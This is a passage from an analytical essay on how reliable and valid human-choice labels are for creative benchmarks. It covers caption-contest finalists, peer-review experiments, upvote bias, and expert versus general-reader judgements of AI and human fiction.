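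Spurious features may also explain part of the gap. After subtracting all the ones they had identified, Spangher and colleagues found that the full model still beat the criteria in only three of 13 tasks. They consider this test too harsh because it also removes real quality that correlates with a spurious feature, as when longer stories are also better. The result still leaves the size of the gap in doubt for most tasks.

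### Crowd favourites as wrong answers

For the caption contest, Spangher and colleagues follow a "standing project rule" against treating crowd ratings of humour as ground truth. They state the rule in their appendix on the contest but don't explain it. It fits their general preference for using choices people made anyway as labels, rather than answers to a researcher's question. But the rule can't rest on a general distrust of popular taste, because they accept upvotes as labels for Reddit jokes and built a separate task that predicts which captions the crowd rated above the contest's median.

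Hessel and colleagues, however, suggest in a footnote that the crowd's rankings may be the more reliable target, because the raters greatly outnumber the editors. Their argument is about reliability, whereas justifying the rule would require an argument that editors are better judges of what "funny" is supposed to mean.

The main comparison therefore sets the three finalists against *hard negatives*, the 20 best-rated captions that the editors did not pick. Choosing the negatives by their ratings creates a selection effect.

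Suppose a contest has 6,000 entries and the crowd ranks the three finalists 2nd, 15th and 60th. The hard negatives are the 20 other captions in the crowd's top 22. The 2nd-place finalist outranks 19 of them, the 15th-place finalist outranks seven, and the 60th-place finalist outranks none. A model that reproduced the crowd's ranking perfectly would therefore put the finalist first in 26 of 60 pairs, or 43%, which is worse than chance. Among all 6,000 entries, the same model would rank the finalists above more than 99% of the others.

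The task therefore measures how the editors' taste differs from the crowd's among captions that the crowd liked, so a low score doesn't show that a model can't recognise a funny caption. Spangher and colleagues report a related imbalance without correcting it. Ninety percent of finalists and hard negatives with at least 100 ratings are above the crowd's median for their contest, compared with half of all captions with that many ratings.

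The two benchmarks can give the same caption opposite labels. Hessel and colleagues count as good some captions that the crowd favoured but the editors passed over, while CreativePreferences counts them as wrong answers. A model that learned to prefer these captions from Hessel and colleagues' labels would lose points for doing so on CreativePreferences.

### What the editors' choice leaves out

The magazine picks three finalists however many good captions arrive. If four captions are equally good, one must be left out and gets the same label as an entry full of typos. Even a model with perfect judgement can only guess when asked to tell that caption from a finalist.

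The damage depends on how many captions are tied for best. Suppose editors choose three finalists from a pool of 23 captions. They pick at random from the captions tied for best, and the rest are clearly worse. The table shows how a model that knows the exact quality of every caption would score.

| Captions tied for best | Good captions labelled "not chosen" | Finalist ranked above another caption | Model's top pick is a finalist |
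|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 97.5% | 75% |
| 10 | 7 | 82.5% | 30% |
| 23 | 20 | 50% | 13% |

With four good captions, the quota on finalists barely affects a score based on all pairs, but it makes a model that has to name a finalist lose a quarter of the points. Hard negatives make ties more likely because they are the captions most likely to be as good as the finalists.

Because the quota is the same in weak weeks as in strong ones, the labels are comparable only within a contest.

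Editors presumably also want three different jokes. *Humor in Collective Discourse* (Radev, Stent and colleagues, 2015) grouped captions by theme for a cartoon that had drawn many jokes about a bull or minotaur avoiding someone, including "if that's theseus, i'm not here" and "if that's theseus, i just left". An editor would be unlikely to print both. Suppose these two captions deserve 9.0 and 8.9 out of 10, and the best captions on other themes deserve 8.5 and 8.0. An editor who wants variety picks the 9.0, the 8.5 and the 8.0, so the 8.9 caption is labelled as worse than the 8.0 one. A benchmark maker could remove near-copies of finalists from the wrong answers, as Hessel and colleagues partly did by thinning out similar captions.

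House style is harder to separate from quality. About 12% of the captions that the editors passed over end in an exclamation mark, compared with 1.6% of finalists. Spangher and colleagues attribute this to the magazine tidying up the punctuation of captions it prints, and they delete the final punctuation from every caption. But editors might also pass over these captions because they seem to try too hard. In that case, deleting the marks removes some evidence of the taste that the benchmark is supposed to measure. The finalists' original entries, if the magazine still has them, would show which explanation is right.

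They had good reason to be strict, because their first attempt to standardize the formatting had left 24 kinds of character, including emoji and dollar signs, that appeared only in captions the editors hadn't chosen. After the stricter cleaning, a simple word-based classifier separated finalists from hard negatives with an AUC of 0.546. Their full model's AUC fell from 0.612 to 0.521, close to guessing, once they subtracted the effect of 38 spurious features.

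Earlier filtering narrows the range of quality among the remaining items, which leaves smaller differences for a model to detect. In CreativePreferences, the best model predicted which papers were accepted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with an AUC of 0.777. The AUC was lower, at 0.639, for predicting which accepted papers were also chosen for a prominent presentation. A quota also limits the number of these presentations, so filtering may not be the only cause of the drop.

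Finally, the people who choose may know things that aren't in the text. Spangher and colleagues compared 36 sketches that aired on the American comedy show *Saturday Night Live* with 36 that the producers cut after the dress rehearsal. Scores based on the scripts predicted which sketches aired no better than chance. The producers had also watched the performances and heard whether the studio audience laughed. With so few sketches, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

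### Whether a second committee would agree

The best way to test whether such choices are reliable is to have someone else make them again. In 2014, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same tenth, roughly, of its submissions. Both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%.

One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Because most papers were rejected, two committees that each accepted 26% of papers at random would disagree on only 39% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.33 for the real committees.

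We can turn this into a benchmark score. Suppose a benchmark pairs a paper that one committee accepted with one it rejected, and the other committee has to identify the accepted paper, guessing at random if it accepted both or rejected both. The other committee would be right about two-thirds of the time. Its detailed scores would break some of those ties, so experts could probably do somewhat better. But a model that scored 70% on such pairs might already predict a committee's decisions about as well as another committee would.

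Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the experiment, followed up the papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They estimated that about half the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. The scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones. For a benchmark, this suggests that labels are more trustworthy when the rejected item is clearly weak than when both items are strong. Citations are an imperfect check, because they also depend on fashion and on how well known the authors are.

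NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review process again. Their analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. If so, prizes are less reliable labels than acceptances, and perhaps so are the results of a contest that picks three captions out of 6,000. The magazine doesn't have a second group of editors judge the entries, so we don't know how many of the same finalists they would pick.

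Spangher and colleagues ran a less direct test for ICLR, using 32,765 papers with an average of 3.8 reviews each. They split each paper's reviewers at random into two halves and found a correlation of 0.54 between the halves' average recommendations. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of about 0.70 for the average of all a paper's reviews. Half the reviewers also predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.881, but this much higher figure is circular because the conference had used those same reviews to make the decision. The NeurIPS experiments avoid this problem because neither committee used the other's reviews to make its decision.

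### Upvotes that follow earlier upvotes

A popular vote doesn't depend on a few people, and its result would be very stable if enough people voted independently. But online voters can often see how others have voted.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested the effect of seeing other people's choices in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

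In the worlds with visible counts, popular songs became more popular, and different songs became popular in different worlds. One song ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. The effect was stronger when the website listed songs in order of popularity. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

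Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on 101,281 comments on a real news-sharing site. They gave randomly chosen comments a single false upvote or downvote as soon as people posted them, and compared them with untouched comments. A false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. A false downvote had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it. The influence was clear for politics and business but not for every topic.

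Adding voters doesn't remove this kind of error. If each vote influences the next, a thousand votes contain much less information than a thousand independent opinions, and the effect of a few chance early votes can persist in the total.

Posting time has a similar effect even if nobody looks at the score. Suppose 1,000 people see an early story and 2% upvote it, while only 150 see a later one and 6% upvote it. The early story gets 20 votes and the later one gets 9. Under a threshold of 10, only the early story counts as popular, although readers who saw the later one were three times as likely to upvote it.

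On r/WritingPrompts, Spangher and colleagues found that posting time and thread position alone predicted which stories were popular with an AUC of 0.829, compared with 0.792 for the full model, which used the stories' text. Some of the early stories' advantage may reflect quality, since committed and practised writers may post sooner. When the researchers compared only stories with similar positions, the full model's lead over the written criteria shrank by about 30%, so the model had not been relying on position alone. For Reddit jokes, adjusting for timing made almost no difference.

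Researchers can control for exposure if they know what caused it. For another set of labels, based on votes for shared links, Spangher and colleagues could at first predict which links were popular with an AUC of 0.844 from circumstances such as the hour, the website linked to and the poster's history. They then balanced popular and unpopular links on those circumstances, which lowered the AUC to 0.508. For tweets, they compared only those that one news outlet had posted on the same day. For jokes, they kept only the top and bottom quarters by score among jokes of similar length, format and topic. The song experiment supports dropping the middle half, because social influence could change the ranks of the songs in the middle most.

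The caption contest is less exposed to these problems because its ranking uses average ratings. Being seen by more people raises a story's upvote total, but it doesn't in itself raise a caption's average.

### Real stakes and informed judges

Despite their many faults, such choices have some advantages over asking paid raters. An editor's choice appears in the magazine and a bad change to a program can break it, while paid raters lose nothing if they pick the worse caption. The people who choose often know the field well and have usually spent more time on an item than a rater would. Spangher and colleagues add that people who know they are being studied tend to fall back on preferences they can explain, which would hide part of what researchers want to measure.

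Some direct evidence suggests that the magazine's editors choose well. Radev and colleagues took 50 cartoons from the contest and asked paid workers to compare pairs of captions without knowing their sources. Seven workers judged each pair. Some captions were the editors' finalists, and others were chosen by more than a dozen automatic methods, such as picking the caption most similar to the other entries. On average, the contest's winners received 1.78 more votes than their opponents, the runners-up 1.54 more and the third-placed captions 0.89 more. Captions from the best automatic method, which picked the most negative caption, received 0.70 more.

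So people other than the magazine's editors also find the finalists funnier than captions chosen by crude rules. But many of the competing captions were weak. Those from two websites devoted to deliberately unfunny entries came close to even, with a margin of −0.09. Beating such captions doesn't show that the finalists were better than the fourth or tenth caption on the editors' list, as a benchmark with hard negatives assumes.

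High stakes also give people more reason to consider things other than quality. An editor has more reason to avoid offending readers or repeating a recent joke, and a software project has more reason to reject good code that nobody has time to maintain. These considerations belong in the label if the benchmark is meant to predict what the editor or project will accept, but they are errors if it is meant to measure how funny a caption is or how good the code is.

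A benchmark maker could find out how serious the errors are, at modest cost, by asking several editors who don't know the original result to compare, say, 200 pairs, each with one finalist and one hard negative. Their rate of agreement with the published choice would have a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. If they chose the finalist only 60% of the time, a model's score of 60% on those pairs would not indicate poor judgement.

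## Where crowds and experts agree and where they do not

An editor and an ordinary reader may disagree about a caption because their tastes differ, or because a single reader's verdict is too noisy to match anyone else's well. Researchers can tell these apart by also comparing the editor with the average of many readers, which the caption contest provides.

### How well people match the caption labels

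Hessel and colleagues had three people each try their ranking task on 100 pairs. Two had co-written the paper and the third knew the project. The three picked the crowd's favourite 83.7% of the time and the editors' finalist 64.6% of the time. If about seven in ten of those pairs carried the editors' label, as in the benchmark overall, the standard errors are roughly 4 points for the crowd figure and 3 for the editors' figure, so the 19-point gap isn't luck.

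The editors' pairs differ from the crowd's in more than who judged them, because most finalists were paired with unrated entries that had only passed a text filter. The editors therefore don't necessarily have odd taste. A language model given only the captions, without the cartoon, scored 64.5% on the editors' pairs, level with the three people, and 59.4% on the crowd's. Finalists apparently differ from their rivals partly in wording, which a model can learn from examples but a person looking for the funnier joke won't use.

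Other studies have tested people only against the crowd's ranking.

| Who judged | What they compared | Match with the crowd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three people close to the research (Hessel and colleagues) | One caption from the top five, one from the middle third | 83.7% |
| Paid workers (Zhang and colleagues) | One caption from ranks 1–10, one from 1000–1009 | 60.8% |
| Paid workers (Zhang and colleagues) | All ten captions from each of those ranges | About 58–59% |
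| Former cartoon editor (Zhang and colleagues) | All ten captions from each of those ranges | 94.3% |
| Five experts, average (Zhou and colleagues) | Rank 1 and rank 1000 | 78% |
| Five experts, majority vote (Zhou and colleagues) | Rank 1 and rank 1000 | 84% |
| Five experts, average (Zhou and colleagues) | Rank 30 and rank 300 | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote (Zhou and colleagues) | Rank 30 and rank 300 | 66% |

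Individual paid workers matched the crowd's ranking little more often than they would have by guessing, while the former editor nearly always agreed with it. Pooling many people's ratings can explain this gap. If 58% of readers prefer the better group of captions in every contest, a majority of 101 readers will pick it about 95% of the time, which is about as well as the editor did.

Lack of effort probably caused some of the workers' errors. Someone who compares two single captions correctly 61% of the time, and who forms a separate impression of each caption, should reach about 80% when comparing two groups of ten by averaging those impressions. The workers were no more accurate with the extra captions, so they probably didn't weigh all twenty. Their tastes may also differ from those of the contest's voters. The workers were recruited through Prolific, a site for paid studies, while the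 voters chose to rate *New Yorker* captions.

The editor's 94.3% calls for some caution because it comes from one person and, judging by its margin of error, about 70 comparisons, of which he got 66 right. He is evidently Bob Mankoff, who created the contest and co-authored the paper. Voters have presumably learned what a good *New Yorker* caption sounds like from the ones the magazine prints, many of which he chose. Hessel and colleagues warn that readers and editors may both prefer captions that resemble earlier winners. His agreement with the crowd is therefore weaker evidence that both recognise a good joke than the same agreement from another magazine's editor would be.

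In 2025, Zhou and colleagues assembled a slightly broader panel of five, made up of Mankoff and four other people well known around the contest. The group included cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts. They judged two pairs from each of 50 contests. Mankoff had the best individual results, 85.3% on the wide pairs and 68% on the close ones.

The experts' agreement with one another helps to show whether they share a taste that the crowd lacks. On the wide pairs, two experts agreed with each other about as often (77%) as they agreed with the crowd (78%). On the close pairs, they agreed more with each other (68%) than with the crowd (61.6%). This could not happen if the experts had leaned towards the crowd's favourite or split evenly on every pair. Their agreement with each other would then be highest if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and even then it would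 only equal their agreement with the crowd, since both would cover all of the unanimous pairs and half of the split ones. Most of the experts must therefore have preferred the crowd's lower-ranked caption on at least some close pairs. But with only 50 pairs, the six-point difference may be chance, and a few of the crowd's labels may be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues compare the experts' average of 78% with the 82.4% of their fine-tuned GPT-4o, and describe the model as having reached the level of human experts. These scores measure agreement with the crowd's preferences. The model had trained on those preferences, while the experts were asked only which caption was funnier, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is as good a judge of jokes as they are.

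### Captions written by a machine

Zhang and colleagues had only six paid workers compare Claude 3 Opus's captions with the human top ten. The workers chose Claude's captions 35.4% of the time (34% in the paper's text), while the editor chose them 1.6% of the time, which would be about one comparison in 62.

Both the editor and the workers preferred the human captions, although those figures look like a sharp disagreement. The workers chose the human top ten over Claude's captions about 65% of the time, more often than they chose it over human captions ranked around 1,000th. Individual workers' judgments are noisy, so the average of a large crowd might have rejected Claude's captions almost as firmly as the editor did. We don't know, because the contest's voters never rated Claude's captions.

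We also can't infer the crowd's opinion from the editor's, even though his judgments closely matched the crowd's on human captions. Suppose each caption is scored out of 10 for its joke and out of 10 for its phrasing. A typical reader gives the joke 90% of the weight and the phrasing 10%, while an editor weighs the two equally.

| Captions | Joke | Phrasing | Reader's verdict | Editor's verdict |
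|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, top ten | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Human, ranked about 1,000th | 5 | 7 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Machine | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

The reader and the editor agree about the human captions because the ones with better jokes also have better phrasing. They disagree about the machine's captions, which have strong jokes but clumsy wording, because they weigh joke and phrasing differently. A test that uses only human captions can't reveal this difference.

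Something like this happened with GPT-4 Turbo, which usually agreed with the crowd on human captions but rated Claude's above the human top ten. The editor's explanation also fits. He thought he had preferred the human captions because they were "better phrased and more concise even independent from being funny", whereas workers making the same comparison were asked to choose the funniest group. His 1.6% therefore partly measures wordiness. Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024, and wordiness is easy to correct, so the figure is weak evidence about captions from current models.

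### Two groups reading the same fiction

The clearest evidence of a gap between experts and other readers comes from fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts, the usual American graduate degree in creative writing. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Three AI models got the same instructions and sample passages. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

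The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. On some trials, participants chose the better-written excerpt. On others, they saw the author's original passage alongside the excerpts and chose the one closer to the author's style. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair.

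Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Each ratio compares the odds that readers choose an AI excerpt with the odds that they choose a human one. Every pair contains one of each, so if readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the ratio is

[p / (1 − p)]².

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore corresponds to choosing the AI excerpt 74% of the time. Treating 8.16 as ordinary odds would incorrectly give 89%. The table shows all the ratios converted this way, along with each group's kappa.

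| Comparison | Writers: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The writers and general readers disagreed about whether the human or prompted AI excerpts were better. For the same texts, a benchmark labeled by the writers would rank the human excerpts well ahead, while one labeled by general readers would rank the AI excerpts slightly ahead.

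Fine-tuning reversed the writers' preference in favour of the AI. The reversal was large for style but modest for quality, where the 95% confidence interval for preferring the AI was about 52% to 63%. General readers still favoured the AI by a wider margin than the writers did.

The writers agreed most about quality in the last row, where their preferences were closest to an even split between human and AI. If kappa refers to the choice between human and AI, two writers picked the same excerpt about 84% of the time, and two general readers about 63%. So the writers mostly agreed on which excerpt was better, though they sometimes preferred the human one and sometimes the AI one. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the pooled verdict of three writers has a reliability of about 0.86, compared with 0.74 for 21 general readers. A team that wants the writers' judgement can therefore get a fairly stable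 label from three of them.

The writers' preferences seem to have changed because fine-tuning removed habits that bothered them and that most other readers either missed or didn't mind. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, those that Pangram scored as more AI-like did much worse with the writers, while general readers hardly penalised them. Clichés, the most obvious candidate for such a habit, accounted for only about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the writers' choices. The writers may also have recognised some excerpts as AI, even though the sources were hidden, and marked them down for that.

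The two conditions aren't perfectly comparable, since the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and covered 30. The human excerpts were imitations commissioned at $75 each from writers most of whom hadn't finished their training. Beating them at imitating Rushdie is impressive, but it doesn't show that a model can write as well as he does.

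General readers also favored AI prose in a *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. The large sample makes that percentage very precise, but only for people who choose to take a newspaper quiz about AI.

### What each group rewards

Readers in the experiment also had to explain their choices, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed these explanations in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*. Their paper evidently reports the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 general readers, so it isn't a replication. They also count majority votes, which makes the preferences look stronger. When judging the quality of prompted excerpts, the majority in groups of three writers chose the human text 82.7% of the time, while individual writers chose it about 73% of the time.

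General readers praised writing that was well organised, flowed well or was easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying why. The writers gave longer explanations (an average of 126 words, against 79 for general readers) and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, how well the passage observed its characters, and whether an image served the theme. They marked excerpts down for explaining too much or for a voice that sounded put on.

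One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for very long sentences. The complaint is a fair report of what the passage was like to read, but it is mistaken as a judgement of style. It should therefore count when measuring which text people would enjoy, but not when judging which is the better imitation of Wallace.

Explanations are imperfect evidence of what caused a choice. The writers earned at least $7.50 per comparison and had all taught writing, so they had both the incentive and the vocabulary to write longer explanations. After the study, one writer admitted looking "primarily for just readability", much the same criterion the general readers gave, and said they had perhaps chosen the easier excerpt over the more original one.

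Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, inferred what readers value from their ratings rather than from explanations. They measured 17 features, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the mood varied, in 1,471 stories from five earlier studies, with ratings by 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a separate model to predict which of two stories that person had rated higher, and recorded which features the model relied on most. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and changes of mood.

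This fits the explanations above, but it doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the groups read different stories. The share of comparisons that AI text won shows how much the comparisons differed between groups.

| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Ordinary writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Five stories written to the same prompt | 12 models | 23.0% |
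| 6 critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The critics compared AI with a well-known novelist or with published magazine fiction, while the business students compared it with film synopses by ordinary people. The business students might also have preferred Pron to GPT-4. The clusters have the same weakness, because if the human stories in one collection happen to have more varied themes, anyone who prefers those stories, for whatever reason, will appear to value varied themes. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence of a difference between groups because both groups judged the same pairs.

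The AI models in these studies are old, and experts' opinions may have shifted since. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had professional writers mark phrases in passages of about 400 words. A phrase counted as creative if it made sense, fitted its context and seemed original. The odds of a phrase being creative were about half as high in text by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as in fiction from *The New Yorker*. Much smaller open models had about the same odds as these two. However, this part of the study had only five passages from each of the two newer models, and the 95% intervals run from about 0.28 to 0.94 times the human odds. The study also had no group of general readers, so it doesn't show whether they would have noticed the difference.

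The professional writers also did not clearly agree on which phrases were original. Saakyan and colleagues report an agreement of 0.78, using a version of kappa that assumes chance agreement of 50%. But the writers called only 7% of phrases original. Two people who each picked 7% at random would agree on 87% of phrases, which this version of kappa would score as 0.74. The standard version would put the writers' agreement at only about 0.15. It tends to give low scores when a label is this rare, but the 0.78 is still not comparable with the 0.67 in the fiction experiment.

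### Voters, fact-checkers and translators

Experts should have a clearer advantage on factual questions, where answers can be right or wrong regardless of taste. Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of Arena's votes by having two graduate students, whom they call experts, judge answers that users had already voted on. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked factual claims with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. They judged 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

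Chiang and colleagues describe the agreement between voters and experts, 72.8% to 83.1%, as high. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of these comparisons, so people would often have agreed by chance. The table estimates chance agreement from how often each judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo, treating every judgement as a choice between the two models.

| Who agreed | Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
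|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 75% | −0.07 |
| Voters and expert 2 | Llama 2 13B | 77.8% | 73% | 0.18 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | Llama 2 13B | 89.8% | 79% | 0.51 |
| Voters and expert 1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 67% | 0.20 |
| Voters and expert 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.1% | 71% | 0.42 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.4% | 76% | 0.16 |

In the first row, the voters and the expert agreed no more often than expected by chance, given that both usually favoured GPT-4 Turbo. The experts agreed well with each other in one comparison and poorly in the other, where expert 2 agreed more with the voters than with expert 1. With 160 votes per comparison, these kappas are imprecise, but they give little reason for confidence in any single vote.

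All three sources of judgement agreed on which model was better. Voters chose GPT-4 Turbo 76% to 81% of the time, and experts chose it 83% to 89% of the time. Random mistakes by voters would produce this pattern, with the same winner but a smaller margin. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But both comparisons were easy, and the votes date from January 2024 or earlier. Since then, the models have improved and Arena's audience has grown much larger. Errors in today's answers are probably harder to spot, and voters who don't look anything up may miss more of them.

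In a 2021 study of machine translation, a ranking of systems based on errors marked by professional translators differed substantially from one based on crowd workers' scores. Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had the professionals mark every error in translations by leading systems from the field's 2020 annual competition, with the whole document in view. The professionals also clearly preferred human translations, which the crowd's scores had not consistently placed above the machine translations.

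The study changed the method as well as the judges, since marking errors requires closer reading than giving a score. But a crowd could still overlook serious errors, because a fluent translation that leaves out a "not" reads well to anyone who doesn't check it against the original. If most raters miss the omission, averaging their scores won't correct the error.

### Three explanations of the gap

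Experts may notice things that other people miss. This is the best explanation for translations and factual answers, where anyone can confirm an error once someone points it out. It may also partly explain the fiction result, if AI prose has repetitive habits that people notice only after reading a lot of it. It works less well for human-written captions, because the crowd's averaged judgments nearly matched the expert's on the wide pairs. Ordinary readers evidently notice what makes those captions funny, though individually they are not very reliable.

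Experts may instead share a trained taste. The 28 writers were aged 25 to 35, lived in the United States and mostly came from a few leading programmes, where students learn to value a distinctive voice and distrust over-explanation. People with such similar training would agree with one another whether or not their standards were right, so high agreement fits both this explanation and the previous one. The writers' switch to preferring fine-tuned AI at least shows that they liked certain qualities in prose, which a machine could supply, and weren't merely loyal to human authors. Experts don't always agree, though. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, kappa between two experts ranged from 0.80 for how well a reply soothed the user to 0.40 for the quality the study calls "endorse".

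Crowds and experts may instead disagree because they are judging different things under the same name. The Arena experts checked facts, and most voters presumably didn't. The former cartoon editor gave credit for concise phrasing in a test of funniness. General readers seem to have taken "better written" to mean easier and more pleasant to read, while the writers took it to mean better crafted. In such cases both groups may be right, and much of the disagreement may disappear if researchers ask a more exact question.

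For fiction, a mixture of the last two explanations seems most likely. Two changes to the experiment would help separate all three. Researchers could ask both groups which excerpt they enjoyed more and, separately, which was more skilfully written. If the groups gave similar answers to each question, they had been judging different things. If a gap remained, researchers could show general readers the writers' reasons and let them choose again. Readers who had overlooked something should change their minds, while those with a different taste should mostly keep their first choice. Some people will defer to any confident argument, so a control group of readers would need to see equally polished arguments for the excerpt the writers rejected.

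## Whether the label measures the quality the benchmark names

When experts and the crowd pick different captions, the disagreement doesn't show whose choice is funnier. More ratings wouldn't show it either, since they make a label more reliable but don't change what it measures. Psychologists have long measured things like intelligence without true scores to compare against. They work out how a valid measure should behave and then check whether theirs does.

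### Tests that need no answer key

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity, of which five matter most here.

| Test | Usual name | Question for caption labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Content validity | Do the labels reflect everything that belongs to funniness, and nothing else? |
| Agreement | Convergent validity | Do other measures of funniness favour the same captions? |
| Independence | Discriminant validity | Are the labels unaffected by things that have nothing to do with funniness? |
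| Prediction | Predictive validity | Do the labels predict anything outside the contest? |
| Effects of use | Consequential validity | What happens once people compete for a good label? |

The other two kinds of validity are face validity, meaning that the measurements look plausible at a glance, and hypothesis validity, which is close to predictive validity. Some benchmark labels lack even face validity. Ying and colleagues found a label of "unsupportive" on the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", which most of their participants found supportive.

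A measure can agree with other measures of the same quality and still fail the test of independence. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that American healthcare providers used to find the patients who most needed extra care. The software measured need by predicted cost. Black patients had often had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and only 18% of the patients one such program selected were Black. The scores failed the test because they partly measured access to care. Comparing them with a second measure based on costs would not have revealed the problem. Jacobs and Wallach give the same warning about scores for the risk of reoffending, which agree with one another partly because they all count arrests.

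Agreement between tests of the same quality is informative only if those tests agree less with tests of other qualities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics benchmarks as its example. If several of them measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate. But if their scores correlate just as strongly with scores on history or translation tests, they may only be measuring how good a model is in general.

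Few benchmark makers run such checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, 35% compared it with other benchmarks of similar qualities, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting. Most papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. These percentages come from human judgements, which were moderately reliable. When a second reviewer read 46 of the papers, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52.

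Alexander and Kling borrow their tests from economists who use surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. These economists have no market price to compare the answers with, so they check whether the answers change in the right direction. Fewer people should vote for a clean-up as its cost rises, and a larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. Alexander and Kling asked six language models to advise a household on such votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 trials of the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a family earning $75,000. We can tell that something is wrong with this advice without knowing the true value of a clean river.

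The two newest models passed every such test that Alexander and Kling could score, yet the values they gave for the improvements were about four and six times as high as people's, so coherent answers can still be wrong. Alexander and Kling tested models' answers, but the same reasoning applies to raters. Raters should no longer find a good caption funny under the wrong cartoon, and they shouldn't find it funnier because it appears first on the page.

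### A model that never saw the cartoon

Hessel and colleagues ran a test of this kind by hiding the cartoon. They fine-tuned T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, once on the captions alone and once on the captions with a human-written description of the cartoon. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| | Matching captions to cartoons | Crowd's pairs | Editors' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
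| Guessing | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| T5-11B, captions only | 19.4 | 59.4 | 64.5 |
| T5-11B, captions and description | 70.8 | 62.3 | 65.6 |
| Three people | 94.0 | 83.7 | 64.6 |

Describing the picture to the model raised its score by 51 points on matching, 3 on the crowd's pairs and 1 on the editors' pairs. On the editors' pairs, the model scored 14.5 points above guessing without the description and 15.6 with it. That difference could easily be luck, since a score on roughly 1,850 pairs has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

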